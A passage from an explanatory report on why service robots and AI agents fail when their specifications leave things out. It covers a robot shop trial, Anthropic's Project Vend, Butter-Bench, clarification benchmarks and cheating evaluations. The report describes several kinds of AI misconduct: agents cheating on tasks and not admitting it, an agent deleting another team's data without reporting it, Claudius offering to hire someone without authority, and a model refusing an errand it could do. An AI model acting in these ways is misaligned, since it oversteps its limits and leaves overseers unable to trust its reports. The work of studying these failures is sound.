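The counts total 1,730 and come from AgiBot itself, as 孙 and 游 (2026) note in *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长*. Two in five are greetings. The other five robots together completed 1,047 tasks, or about one every seven minutes each, although that rate also depends on how many customers wanted something.

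These are counts of completed tasks, so they don't show how many attempts failed. AgiBot disclosed more about a factory job. Pan Ge reports that eight G2s on an electronics production line in June completed 64,828 operations in six days with a success rate of 99.97%, which implies about 20 failures. A success rate for the shop would have been more useful than the total, especially for hot food.

### Who set the pass mark, and who helped

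AgiBot seems to have designed its own test. 紫牛新闻's *智元“ AI WAVE”定档10月22日* (2026) shows that the company announced the trial in advance as the finale to seven product launches. Gasgoo describes the measures as the store's own, but Ren Guanghui, a vice president of AgiBot's research centre, listed them. They included success on the first attempt, response time, recovery from faults and how often a human took over. 新智元 lists four others, which the livestream's host watched while playing the head of human resources: time on duty, number of services, performance across the shifts and customer ratings. Neither list gives a score that a robot had to reach.

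The rules barred human demonstrations and manual adjustment on site, according to 东方财富网's *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026), and 新智元 adds that no human manager was present on the night shift. But technical experts took part in the show as "mentors", and technicians said they had found the fetching robot idle when it should have been working and had given it timed patrols. 新智元 does not say when they did this. If it was during the 24 hours, the robot passed with help that the rules excluded.

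Łysoń (2026), in *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*, asked how much of the work was really autonomous. AgiBot could have answered by publishing the number of human takeovers, which Ren said the company tracked, but the headline totals leave that number out.

The number matters because some shop robots depend heavily on people customers cannot see. China Youth Daily's *有了工牌的机器人，什么时候真正“顶班”* (2026) describes robots from the company Lingyu that hand out food samples in Beijing supermarkets. A remote operator with a virtual-reality headset controls the robot for 40 minutes, and then it dances autonomously for half an hour. Lingyu's marketing head, Zhou Bozhen, said the company was open about this because buyers who expect full autonomy may later discover that people are operating the robot.

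### The robot that left and the robot that waited

Accounts of the cleaning robot's departure differ. Tech Times UK's *Even Robots Can Get Fired* (2026), citing the Chinese site ITHome, reports that the robot came across an overflowing bin at night, left its route, went outside and did not return to its position. Pan Ge adds that it went to look for another bin. Gasgoo doesn't mention a bin and blames poor "positional stability", meaning the robot drifted off its route.

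If Pan Ge is right, there was a requirement gap. Even a robot that cleared tables perfectly would need somewhere to put the rubbish, and apparently nobody had told this one to stay in the shop. The problem would not have arisen if the bin had had room, but full bins are common in convenience stores and the designers should have planned for one. An instruction to stay inside and call someone would probably have prevented the problem. Better sensing would not have helped, because the robot had correctly detected that the bin was full.

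If Gasgoo is right, this was a performance shortfall, because a robot that has lost track of where it is can't reliably follow an instruction to stay inside. The robot's records could presumably show which account is correct.

The robot's other mistakes were less dramatic. It misperceived the grain of a wooden table as a coffee stain and kept scrubbing, although 紫牛新闻 had reported on the first day that the robots could tell patterns from spills. It also mistook a customer's food for rubbish. 新智元 reports that it threw the food away, while Pan Ge reports that it almost did. Recognising the food might not have been enough, because a half-eaten bun is rubbish only if its owner has finished, and a human cleaner would ask. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes the same problem for an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which has to treat a mobile phone differently from a sweet wrapper.

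The verdict on the shelf robot is harder to understand. According to Pan Ge, it detected gaps but waited for an order before filling them. But 紫牛新闻 had reported that it began restocking unprompted on the first day, and 新智元 describes it putting back chewing gum that a visitor had moved. It also completed more tasks than the coffee robot, which passed. Perhaps it reacted to misplaced goods but not to empty spaces, or slowed down later. The show had also cast it as a slacker, with a name that roughly means "weary king", so the verdict may have been partly entertainment.

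If it did wait for orders, "restock the shelves" did not specify who should start the work. Timed patrols might have been enough, as they apparently were for the fetching robot.

Better instructions would not have stopped the hot-food robot from dropping the corn. 东方财富网 describes a similar problem at a well-known convenience chain that tried a robot as a night shop assistant. In summer, condensation formed on the glass bottles and the robot kept dropping them. It also struggled with complicated packaging, and the project failed. If its designers had tested only dry bottles, this was an environment gap, but closing it would still have required a better grip.

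### A shop in Hong Kong and a hotel in Shenzhen

*A New Store in Hong Kong Has No Human Employees* (Landymore, 2026) describes a pop-up shop on Hong Kong's Hung Hom waterfront with a single humanoid robot in place of staff. The robot, Xiao Gai, from the Beijing company Galbot, is meant to stock shelves, fetch items and take payment around the clock in a portable "capsule", selling anything from snacks to over-the-counter medicines. Galbot predicted that the novelty would bring up to 40% more people to the area, and planned another 100 such shops in ten cities.

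That was in June 2026, and the number of visitors was only a forecast. Pan Ge's count of more than 200 capsule sites in over 50 Chinese cities by November shows that Galbot can place its shops. It doesn't show whether they sell much or how often a person has to come and help. Landymore does not explain who brings the stock to the capsule or who picks up a dropped bottle.

The same model has worked in a Beijing branch of FamilyMart since April. Financial News' *“春晚机器人”入职便利店* (2026) reports that it greets customers, hands over sausages and cold drinks, and makes coffee. At Galbot's automated pharmacies, the robots run the shop at night and people do a little of the work by day. Pan Ge is less impressed and describes a customer who waited a full minute at the FamilyMart for an ear of corn. The basic robot costs 699,000 yuan, about 155 times the lowest monthly wage that FamilyMart advertises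 in Beijing. If it could replace three employees on that wage, it would pay for itself in a little over four years, not counting repairs and support work.

The hotel planned in Shenzhen for 2027 has no guests yet, so there are no failures to examine. *World's First Robot-Run Hotel Set to Open in China by 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists check-in, luggage, cleaning, room service and security as jobs for machines from Pudu Robotics. The robot hotel in Sasebo had given robots several of those jobs by 2015, but staff still had to copy passports and many guests carried their own bags. The Shenzhen hotel's plans could still be checked to see if they allow for steps and for the identity documents guests will bring.

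### A shopkeeper made of software

In Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, let a language model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, initially ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices, message customers and ask Andon Labs to restock the shop.

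Claudius received short instructions, part of which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*. It owned a vending machine, and "your task is to generate profits from it". It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius was also told how much the machine could hold and not to order much more than that.

Claudius lost money. Anthropic reports that a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up almost all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it said it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

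These were mostly performance shortfalls. The requirement was to make a profit, and a shopkeeper that met it perfectly would have taken the $100. If the designers had assumed ordinary customers, the discounts also involved an environment gap, because Anthropic's staff tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree.

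One episode fits none of the explanations well. On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The set-up had led Claudius to expect email when it was using the messaging service Slack, but Anthropic does not know whether this triggered the confusion.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. It also worked with two other agents, a manager called Seymour Cash and one that made branded clothing. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

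Because so much changed at once, we can't tell from the profits which change helped most. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a procedure that made Claudius research the price and delivery time before quoting them. This was a more detailed instruction, but it worked partly because Claudius had better research tools.

The manager, Seymour Cash, was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, and giveaways halved. But it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the whole price instead of part of it. Discounts had become a proxy for lost revenue. Seymour Cash also refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many as it refused. Its arithmetic was also unreliable. One message understated the sales still needed to reach a $15,000 target by about $64.

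Customers could still lead the agents into mistakes. An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. Neither agent saw a problem until a colleague mentioned a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures. An agent that was perfect at making a profit might have signed too, so the missing requirement was to obey the law. But adding that requirement would not have told the agents about the onion ban, which few human shopkeepers would know about either. A rule that a person must approve unusual contracts would have been more useful.

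When someone reported thefts, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone, and its instructions could have stated that. Claudius also accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted on the manager's name, and as a result announced that a member of staff had become chief executive. Checking the votes would have prevented this.

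People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of trouble. In 2026, an agent took charge of a café in Stockholm. Landymore reports that it spent most of its budget in barely a month and ordered 3,000 latex gloves. An order limit would have prevented the glove order, but without seeing the agent's instructions, it is hard to say whether it ignored a limit or never had one.

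### Passing the butter

Andon Labs also tested language models that steer a robot. For Butter-Bench, Sharrock and colleagues used a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms. The robot's own software handled the driving, so the test measured only the orchestrator, the language model that chose the robot's actions. The model could tell the robot to drive, turn or take photographs, and it could consult a map and exchange messages with people in the office.

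The errand was to bring someone butter. The researchers split it into five parts and also tested it whole, giving each of six models five attempts at every task. Three people did the same tasks by remote control, without knowing the layout beforehand. The counts below were calculated from the published success rates.

| Task | Models' successes out of 30 | Human success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 19 | 100% |
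| Work out which one holds the butter | 13 | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0 | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 3 | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 6 | 100% |
| Do the whole errand within 15 minutes | 8 | 100% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, and the people averaged 95%. A version of Gemini trained further for robotics scored only 27%. All six models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so how they failed is more useful than their scores, which are a poor guide to what a robot could do now.

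Failures to wait for confirmation look like a problem with the instruction. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and went back to its charger six seconds later. One of the three people apparently failed this task too, which suggests that the need to wait was not obvious. Adding "Do not leave until the recipient replies" to the instruction would probably have prevented most of these failures.

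In the empty-desk case, by contrast, the map was wrong about where the recipient sat, which is an environment gap. Every human noticed and asked, but none of the 30 model attempts did, although the camera could show that nobody was there. A written rule for absent recipients might have helped here, but the people had not needed one.

Other failures came from poor spatial skill. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly picked out the bag that likely held the butter and turned to get a better look. It overshot, turned too far back, and gave up with "I'm lost!" Sharrock and colleagues scored this as a failure but acknowledged that seeking more information is often a good habit.

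The testers also put models under pressure by making the battery run low and offering to fix the charger in return for a favour. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of a laptop screen showing a confidential document. It may not have recognised what was on the screen, in which case a rule against sharing secrets would not have stopped it.

### A fuller instruction or better skill

The table applies the questions about cause to failures from all these trials. For an agent without sensors, "perfect sensing" means having accurate information.

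| Failure | Remains if the written task is done perfectly? | Vanishes if people and place are as assumed? | Vanishes with perfect sensing? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner leaves to find a bin | Yes | Yes | No | Instruction |
| Cleaner drifts out of the shop | No | Unclear | Yes | Skill |
| Shelf robot waits for orders | Yes, if the task was to restock on request | No | No | Instruction |
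| Robot drops wet bottles | No | Yes, if designers assumed dry ones | Perhaps | Skill |
| Claudius ignores a $100 offer | No | No | No | Skill |
| Claudius gives unwise discounts | No | Yes | No | Both |
| Agents agree to an onion contract | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they know the law | Instruction to get approval |
| Claudius accepts a false vote | No | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Robot leaves before the butter is taken | Depends on the wording | Only if recipients act at once | No | Instruction |
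| Robot misses that someone has moved | No | Yes | No | Skill |

The remaining question, whether the system would have been withdrawn anyway, matters little here. Only the night robot that broke bottles was withdrawn because of a failure. AgiBot's trial was due to end after 24 hours, Butter-Bench was a test, and Anthropic expanded its shop.

Whether a failure counts as a missing instruction or a missing skill depends partly on what the maker promised. A human cleaner told to keep the tables clear knows without being told not to wander off at night. If a company sells a robot as able to work out such things and it wanders off, the robot lacks a skill, even though the shop could fix the problem by adding an instruction. A shop that has to add many such instructions is doing part of the maker's work.

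In a few cases someone did add the missing instruction, with mixed results. Better prompts reduced Claudius's discounts, though its customers were also tiring of asking for them. Llama 4 Maverick refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, even though its prompt explained what kind of body it had and what it could do.

The clearest case came from Andon Labs' tests, in which models tried to drive the wheeled robot down stairs. The models began to avoid stairs once the researchers told them that the robot had wheels, but they often could not tell stairs from a ramp in the camera images. One model, trying to warn people about some stairs, moved closer to take a photograph and drove off the edge.

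## Whether more general systems narrow or widen specification gaps

An older delivery robot avoids stairs only if someone has marked them on its map. A more general system could avoid unmarked stairs if it recognises them and can predict that a wheeled robot would fall. Generality should therefore help with requirements nobody wrote down. But it also lets a robot take on more work, and pursue its goal harder, than the person who wrote its instructions anticipated.

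### Contracts that leave out the vase

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's goal with a contract between people. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday may not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. The people drafting it can't think of everything, and thinking of more takes time. They may also leave out something that matters because a court couldn't verify it, or because they expect to know more later and renegotiate. Designers of AI systems face much the same limits, so the paper calls gaps in an AI's goal "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

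Incomplete contracts still work because people fill in the gaps. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. The worker can predict what people would consider wrong, and she has reasons to care, since she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed.

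Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a machine that can work out the norms wherever it is and count violations against an action when choosing what to do. They don't suggest writing a community's norms into the machine, because norms depend too much on context. If a robot is carrying boxes of equipment for trauma patients, nobody minds if it breaks a vase, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods.

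Today's language models have much of the first ability. Almost any of them, asked about the vase, would advise walking around it. This knowledge could help most with conditions that no designer listed. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) compare two scenes in which a car's sensors find similar free road ahead: a highway with a queue in the next lane, and a street beside a school at the end of the day, where children may step out between parked cars. They argue that if-then rules can't cover all such scenes and that AI is a promising way to understand them. But they warn that a system made entirely of AI is harder to check, because engineers can't validate its parts separately.

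### Whether agents notice what is missing

A worker who is unsure about the vase can ask. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents do the same. It used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting the permissions on a folder. One version was complete, and the others blurred or removed the goal, the context (such as which source to use) or the constraints on what the agent could do. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its information and carry out its actions, for a total of 20,160 runs.

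| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the goal was missing, which a manager would notice. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as ever but nearly always broke those constraints, which someone would notice only by checking how the agent did the task.

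The 4.7% figure is a harsh measure of common sense, because the agents never saw the rules and had tools that encouraged violations. A new employee would probably break some of the rules too. The versions with blurred constraints are a fairer test, since the agents had some hint that a limit existed. The agents kept to the constraints in 46.6% of those runs.

Agents rarely asked for clarification. They did so in 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete runs in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% of them in the fourth. All four harnesses used the same five models, so a company can apparently make an agent ask more often without changing the model.

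Nobody answered the agents' questions during the experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by substituting results from runs with complete instructions. Answers would have raised the share of runs that met both the goal and the constraints from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. The agents seem to have asked mainly when they were stuck, and they could keep working without knowing the constraints.

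An agent that asks about everything is no use either. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, allowed for this by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask. It gets credit only for handling both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero, and one that chooses at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

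The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. The top score was 69.4% on pairs with a missing detail and 53.3% on pairs with an ambiguous instruction. Many failures happened even though the agent had the relevant information. When a problem emerged during a task, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already received a result that revealed it.

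These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have since appeared. But models that were better at tasks were not reliably better at holding back. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models were better at acting and worse at holding back. Restraint can evidently improve, but developers have to work on it separately from task performance.

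Telling a model to ask clarifying questions doesn't seem to be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted this way either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) suggests this is because training mostly teaches models to answer. Li, Wu and Meng instead trained a model with two rewards, one for questions whose answers made the correct response more likely, and one for asking only when the query was ambiguous. It outperformed a larger model, though at answering questions rather than running errands.

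In a hospital, every question a robot asks is also support work for whoever answers it. If *p* is the chance that the robot has misunderstood, *L* the cost of acting on the mistake and *c* the cost of the interruption, asking is worthwhile when

$$p \times L > c$$

If a question takes two minutes of a nurse's time and a mistake takes 20 minutes to put right, the robot should ask when it is more than 10% likely to be wrong. If the mistake would take two hours to put right, it should ask when that likelihood is above 1.7%. The robot therefore needs to estimate how serious a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. But Liu and colleagues found that agents were no better at holding back when an action would change something, such as deleting a file, than when the task was only to report.

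### More jobs, and more conditions to leave out

A robot that does one job in one corridor might have a 1% chance of serious trouble from a condition nobody listed. A general robot that does 20 jobs in ten places has 200 combinations of job and place. If each combination has the same independent 1% chance, the chance of serious trouble in at least one is about 87%. Lowering that to 1% would require reducing the chance for each combination to about 0.005%.

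This comparison is slightly biased against the general robot, because a hospital with 200 single-purpose robots would also face the 87%. The hospital should care about how much trouble it has per completed job. By that measure, a general robot is preferable if it handles unexpected situations even slightly better.

But a hospital that bought 200 single-purpose robots would have had 200 occasions to assess the job and the place. A general robot can start a new job as soon as someone asks, or when it decides that its existing job requires one. By one account, the table-clearing robot in Shanghai left the shop to find another bin, and nobody had assessed it for work on the street.

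### When more deliveries do harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically how pursuing an incomplete goal can backfire. In its model, a person wants more of several features of the world, but the robot's goal includes only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, so the robot eventually can't increase one without reducing another. The robot changes the world step by step to raise its score on its own goal, and gets as close as it can to the maximum.

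Suppose a hospital cares about deliveries, *d*, and undisturbed staff time, *s*, which share a budget of 10 units. The true value to the hospital is

$$V = \sqrt{d} + \sqrt{s}, \qquad d + s = 10$$

Because of the square roots, each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The robot's goal includes only deliveries, and the hospital starts with two units of deliveries.

| Deliveries | Undisturbed staff time | True value |
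|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A weak robot that can only raise deliveries to five helps the hospital somewhat. One that reaches eight leaves the hospital no better or worse off than before, and one that reaches ten does real damage, even though its score is twice the weak robot's. After a successful pilot with the weak robot, the hospital could easily decide to buy the strong one.

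Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot's efforts settle at a final state, every feature missing from its goal ends up at its minimum. For example, if a delivery robot's goal omits staff time, the robot can score higher by trading more of it for deliveries as long as any is left. This isn't always a disaster, since the missing feature might be worth little.

Their main theorem covers the cases that do end badly. If some feature missing from the goal can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push the world's value down to any given level, however low, or below it. This holds for every incomplete goal exactly when, for any given value, the set of achievable states worth at least that much is compact. Roughly, this means changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. In the hospital example, staff time can't go below zero, so the damage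 stops at 3.16. If the robot's goal left out patients' safety, things could get much worse.

The theorem also assumes that the goal never changes and that more always counts as better, so it doesn't apply to many service robots. A robot that only answers requests will make five deliveries if ward staff ask for five, then stop. Anthropic instructed its shopkeeping agent to generate profits, a goal with no such limit.

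Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the robot leave every unmentioned feature as it is, so that any gain by its own measure is a real gain. In the hospital example, this is safe but doesn't help. With staff time fixed at eight and the whole budget in use, the robot can't add any deliveries, so the hospital stays at 4.24 instead of reaching 4.47. They acknowledge that this remedy is also hard to build, because the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

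The other remedy is to keep updating the goal. At regular intervals, a person checks the situation and either switches the robot off or gives it a goal made up of whatever matters most at that point. When deliveries are at two, a small increase in deliveries is worth twice as much as an equal increase in staff time, so "make more deliveries" is a good goal. At five, the two increases are worth the same, and the hospital should stop adding deliveries.

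This works only if any staff time the robot takes goes into deliveries and the robot doesn't change too much between reviews. With a review every four weeks, a robot that adds one unit a week reaches six by the first review, where the value is 4.45, just past its peak. A robot that adds two units a week reaches ten by then, and the value has already fallen to 3.16.

The dispatch software in Siwek and Świetlicka's simulated hospital had a milder version of the same problem, because its goal left out staff time.

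### How often agents cheat

Krentsel and colleagues expect AI agents to exploit omissions in requirements more than human developers do. Agents can make revisions orders of magnitude faster than people, and each test result gives them more information about what the test rewards. Human developers also interpret requirements using context that the document leaves out. For example, they know that a database should store what people put in it. An agent may know this too, but nobody can count on it to apply that knowledge. More AI reviewers won't necessarily help, because they would work from the same incomplete document.

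Unlike a robot that follows a script, an agent can also widen a gap by making something up. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that invents a business rule and silently drops duplicate refund requests. Similarly, Anthropic's shopkeeper agent imagined a conversation with a supplier's employee.

In recent tests, how often agents took improper shortcuts varied greatly by model. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, reported how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes four models' figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the same tests.

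| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the incidents, in which an agent was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This is close to the vase in the box-carrying example, since most people would check with the other team first.

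All of these models are general, yet the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and Google's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Generality alone can't explain how much an agent cheats. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view after testing models on hacking exercises. Every model tried to cheat at times, but AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* finds no clear trend with capability and suggests that training accounts for much of the difference between models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates from 9.1% to 14.1% for several OpenAI and Anthropic models, over 475 runs each. Those models are older than the ones that did best in Gray Swan's tests, and the tasks were different, so the two sets of rates don't show whether cheating has declined.

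Not every case of cheating exploits a specification gap, either. AISI's definition includes breaking an explicit rule, which is a performance shortfall. Stating the rule does help. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) cut cheating on a set of hacking tasks from 33.0% to 8.5% with a stern prompt that listed the forbidden behaviour. But even well-written rules can fail in ordinary use. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that 120 of 402 published add-ons for agents broke their own safety rules on harmless requests.

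AISI's transcripts are also relevant to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison with contracts. In some runs, a model wrote about whether an action would count as cheating and then took the action anyway. It could recognise the norm but didn't give it enough weight. The worker in the comparison gives norms weight because the worker cares about the consequences.

For a shop choosing an agent in 2026, the model and how the harness handles questions may matter more than how general the system is. Generality seems most likely to help when an unexpected condition stops the work or is easy to see, such as a missing goal or a flight of stairs. It helps least with a limit that nobody stated, because the agent can finish the job without discovering it.

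### Where the comparison with service robots fails

Most of the robots that hotels, shops and hospitals gave up on followed a route or a script and did not optimise anything. When a TUG interrupted a nurse on a cancer ward, the interruption did not raise any score it was maximising, and the robot would not have learned to interrupt her more effectively over another year. These cases are good evidence about what people leave out of a specification, since the same kinds of organisation will write instructions for the new systems, but they are weak evidence about how a capable optimiser behaves when something is left out.

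The older robots were also slow. A delivery robot that takes a nurse away from her patients does so once per trip, while a software agent can repeat a mistake hundreds of times in a morning. Krentsel and colleagues warn that automatic deployment can spread one wrongly accepted change to many users before anyone reviews it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy depends on people reacting faster than the system changes things, which is much easier with a robot that moves at walking pace.

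People could also see the older robots fail. In Sønderborg, everyone in the corridor knew when a robot was stuck. An agent that breaks an unstated constraint may leave behind work that looks finished, and asking it what happened may not help. The models AISI tested didn't consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Staff can't work around a problem they haven't noticed, so workarounds, one of the usual signs of a failed deployment, may never appear.

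Switching off a service robot usually ended the trouble, although its cart could still block a corridor. A manager can also stop a software agent, but the orders it has placed and the promises it has made remain. Stopping the agent at the café in Stockholm, for example, would still have left the café with the 3,000 latex gloves the agent had ordered.

In other ways, the comparison underrates general systems. The older robots could rarely explain themselves. A robot with a language model could have told the kitchen staff in Aabenraa that it was only waiting its turn. A more general concierge robot in Sasebo could have looked up the flight times. General systems would probably avoid some of the documented failures.

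General-purpose robots fall somewhere between the two. Those in the Shanghai shop worked slowly and in view of the customers, so a person could watch them and step in, much as with an older robot. But AgiBot's robots share their tips overnight, so one wrong tip could spread by the next morning to every shop that uses the robots.

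## Writing and testing the specification of a deployment

A shop worried about wrong tips spreading between robots overnight could require the maker to try each update on one robot first. The specification should include this rule, along with what the shop wants from the robot and the conditions it will face there. The maker can supply part of this, but only the shop knows how many minutes its staff can spare or when the local school lets out.

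### What to write down

An outcome is much easier to judge if the specification gives a starting value and names who will judge it. Chili's published a 99% standard for its serving robot that included no figure for speed or sales, and a new chief executive later judged the robot on both. "Staff spend an hour less a day on cleaning" is a better outcome, provided somebody measured cleaning time before the robot arrived. The judge should also hear from people who gain nothing from the robot, like the porters in Sønderborg, because they notice its drawbacks first. Krentsel and colleagues suggest having reviewers look for ways to meet the requirements while defeating their intent. A waiter could probably have told such reviewers how a robot might pass the 99% test and still be a nuisance.

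Stating the operating conditions can keep a hotel from buying luggage robots for a building with steps. The conditions cover place, time and surroundings. For cars, ISO (2022) also includes the state of the vehicle, such as its speed and how well it can sense. For a service robot, that could mean a clean camera and a charged battery. Some conditions need constant checking, such as the wireless network on the Helsinki ward, where a signal meter would have been enough. Krentsel and colleagues recommend a monitor for each important assumption, because an assumption can fail before the robot does anything visibly wrong.

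Limiting the number of staff minutes a robot may use prevents a hospital from judging it a success by its delivery count while nurses lose time. The limit should cover the time of everyone who handles the robot, at both ends of a trip. It can also restrict when the robot asks people for help, as the availability rule did in the simulated hospital.

The specification should list both expected conduct and foreseeable misuse. Expected conduct is what people do without thinking about the robot, such as leaving boxes in a corridor. Foreseeable misuse is using the robot in a way its maker didn't intend, which ISO notes can come from overconfidence in the system. For cars, ISO separates misuse that sets off dangerous behaviour from misuse that leaves people less able to deal with it, such as a driver falling asleep instead of supervising. Service robots have supervisors too, and at one university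 front desk, the person watching the robots went to a meeting and a stuck robot overheated. If a deployment relies on a supervisor, the specification should also cover times when nobody is watching.

Krentsel and colleagues say a system should ask for help when reasonable readings of an instruction lead to different actions, or when a case is unlike any that people have already decided. Inventing awkward cases beforehand can expose many of the ambiguous instructions. If nobody is available to answer, Krentsel and colleagues would limit the system to reversible actions. For instance, a robot that finds a half-eaten bun could leave it on the table, since throwing it away is harder to undo.

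The entry on stopping should specify where the robot should stop as well as when. Car engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a state that reduces risk when a vehicle can't finish its trip. The robots in Sønderborg stopped in the middle of the corridor, which protected the person in front of them but blocked the next truck.

The specification should name the person who will rescue the robot on each shift. Of the 36 papers on robot minders that Porfirio and colleagues reviewed, ten described minders with training and four described minders without it. The other 22 apparently didn't report whether the minders were trained. So far, people who already had other duties have tended to do the upkeep. Rescuers who are seldom needed get little practice, so it makes sense to rehearse a rescue on a quiet morning.

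Finally, a trial needs an end date and conditions for ending it early. When Fabio's week in the Edinburgh supermarket was over, newspapers reported that the shop had fired it. A more serious problem is that people become attached to a project. In Odense, the technical manager's enthusiasm kept at least one employee from telling him about the robots' faults. Agreeing on what would count as failure is easier before the trial starts.

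### A cleaning robot for an invented supermarket

Suppose a supermarket with eight aisles wants to try a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot sweeps, mops small spills, picks up litter and puts it in a bin near the tills. Staff now spend 150 minutes a day on this work. The shop's first draft of a specification might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Staff spend at most 90 minutes a day on floors and litter, including time spent on the robot. The floors stay as clean as before. |
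| Judge | A shift leader scores ten fixed spots at noon and 6 p.m. The manager decides, after asking a cleaner, a shelf stacker and a cashier. |
| Operating conditions | Indoors only, aisles 1 to 8, from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. At least 1.5 metres of free width, no broken glass, battery above 20%. Top speed 0.5 metres a second. |
| Staff minutes | 30 a day: 12 for emptying, cleaning and charging, and 18 for everything else |
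| Expected conduct | Customers steer trolleys around the robot. Staff leave stock cages in aisles for up to 20 minutes. |
| Foreseeable misuse | Children chase it or block it. Customers hand it rubbish or ask it for directions. Somebody presses the stop button. |
| Asking for help | Message the shift leader if the bin is full, an aisle has been blocked for five minutes, an object may belong to someone, or nothing here covers the case. After two minutes without an answer, do only what someone can undo. |
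| Stopping | Brake if anyone is less than a metre ahead. If the way stays blocked for 30 seconds, turn back. Wait in one of two marked bays, never at an exit or a till. |
| Rescue | The shift leader, or the senior cashier if the shift leader is busy. Both have an hour's training. After five minutes, push the robot into the storeroom and call the supplier. |
| End of trial | After eight weeks the robot leaves unless the manager decides to keep it. The trial stops early after any injury, or after five days in a row above 30 staff minutes. |

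If the robot meets these targets, staff still spend 60 minutes cleaning and 30 minutes on the robot, so the shop saves an hour a day. Before anyone switches the robot on, the manager can test the draft against some awkward cases.

#### An overflowing bin

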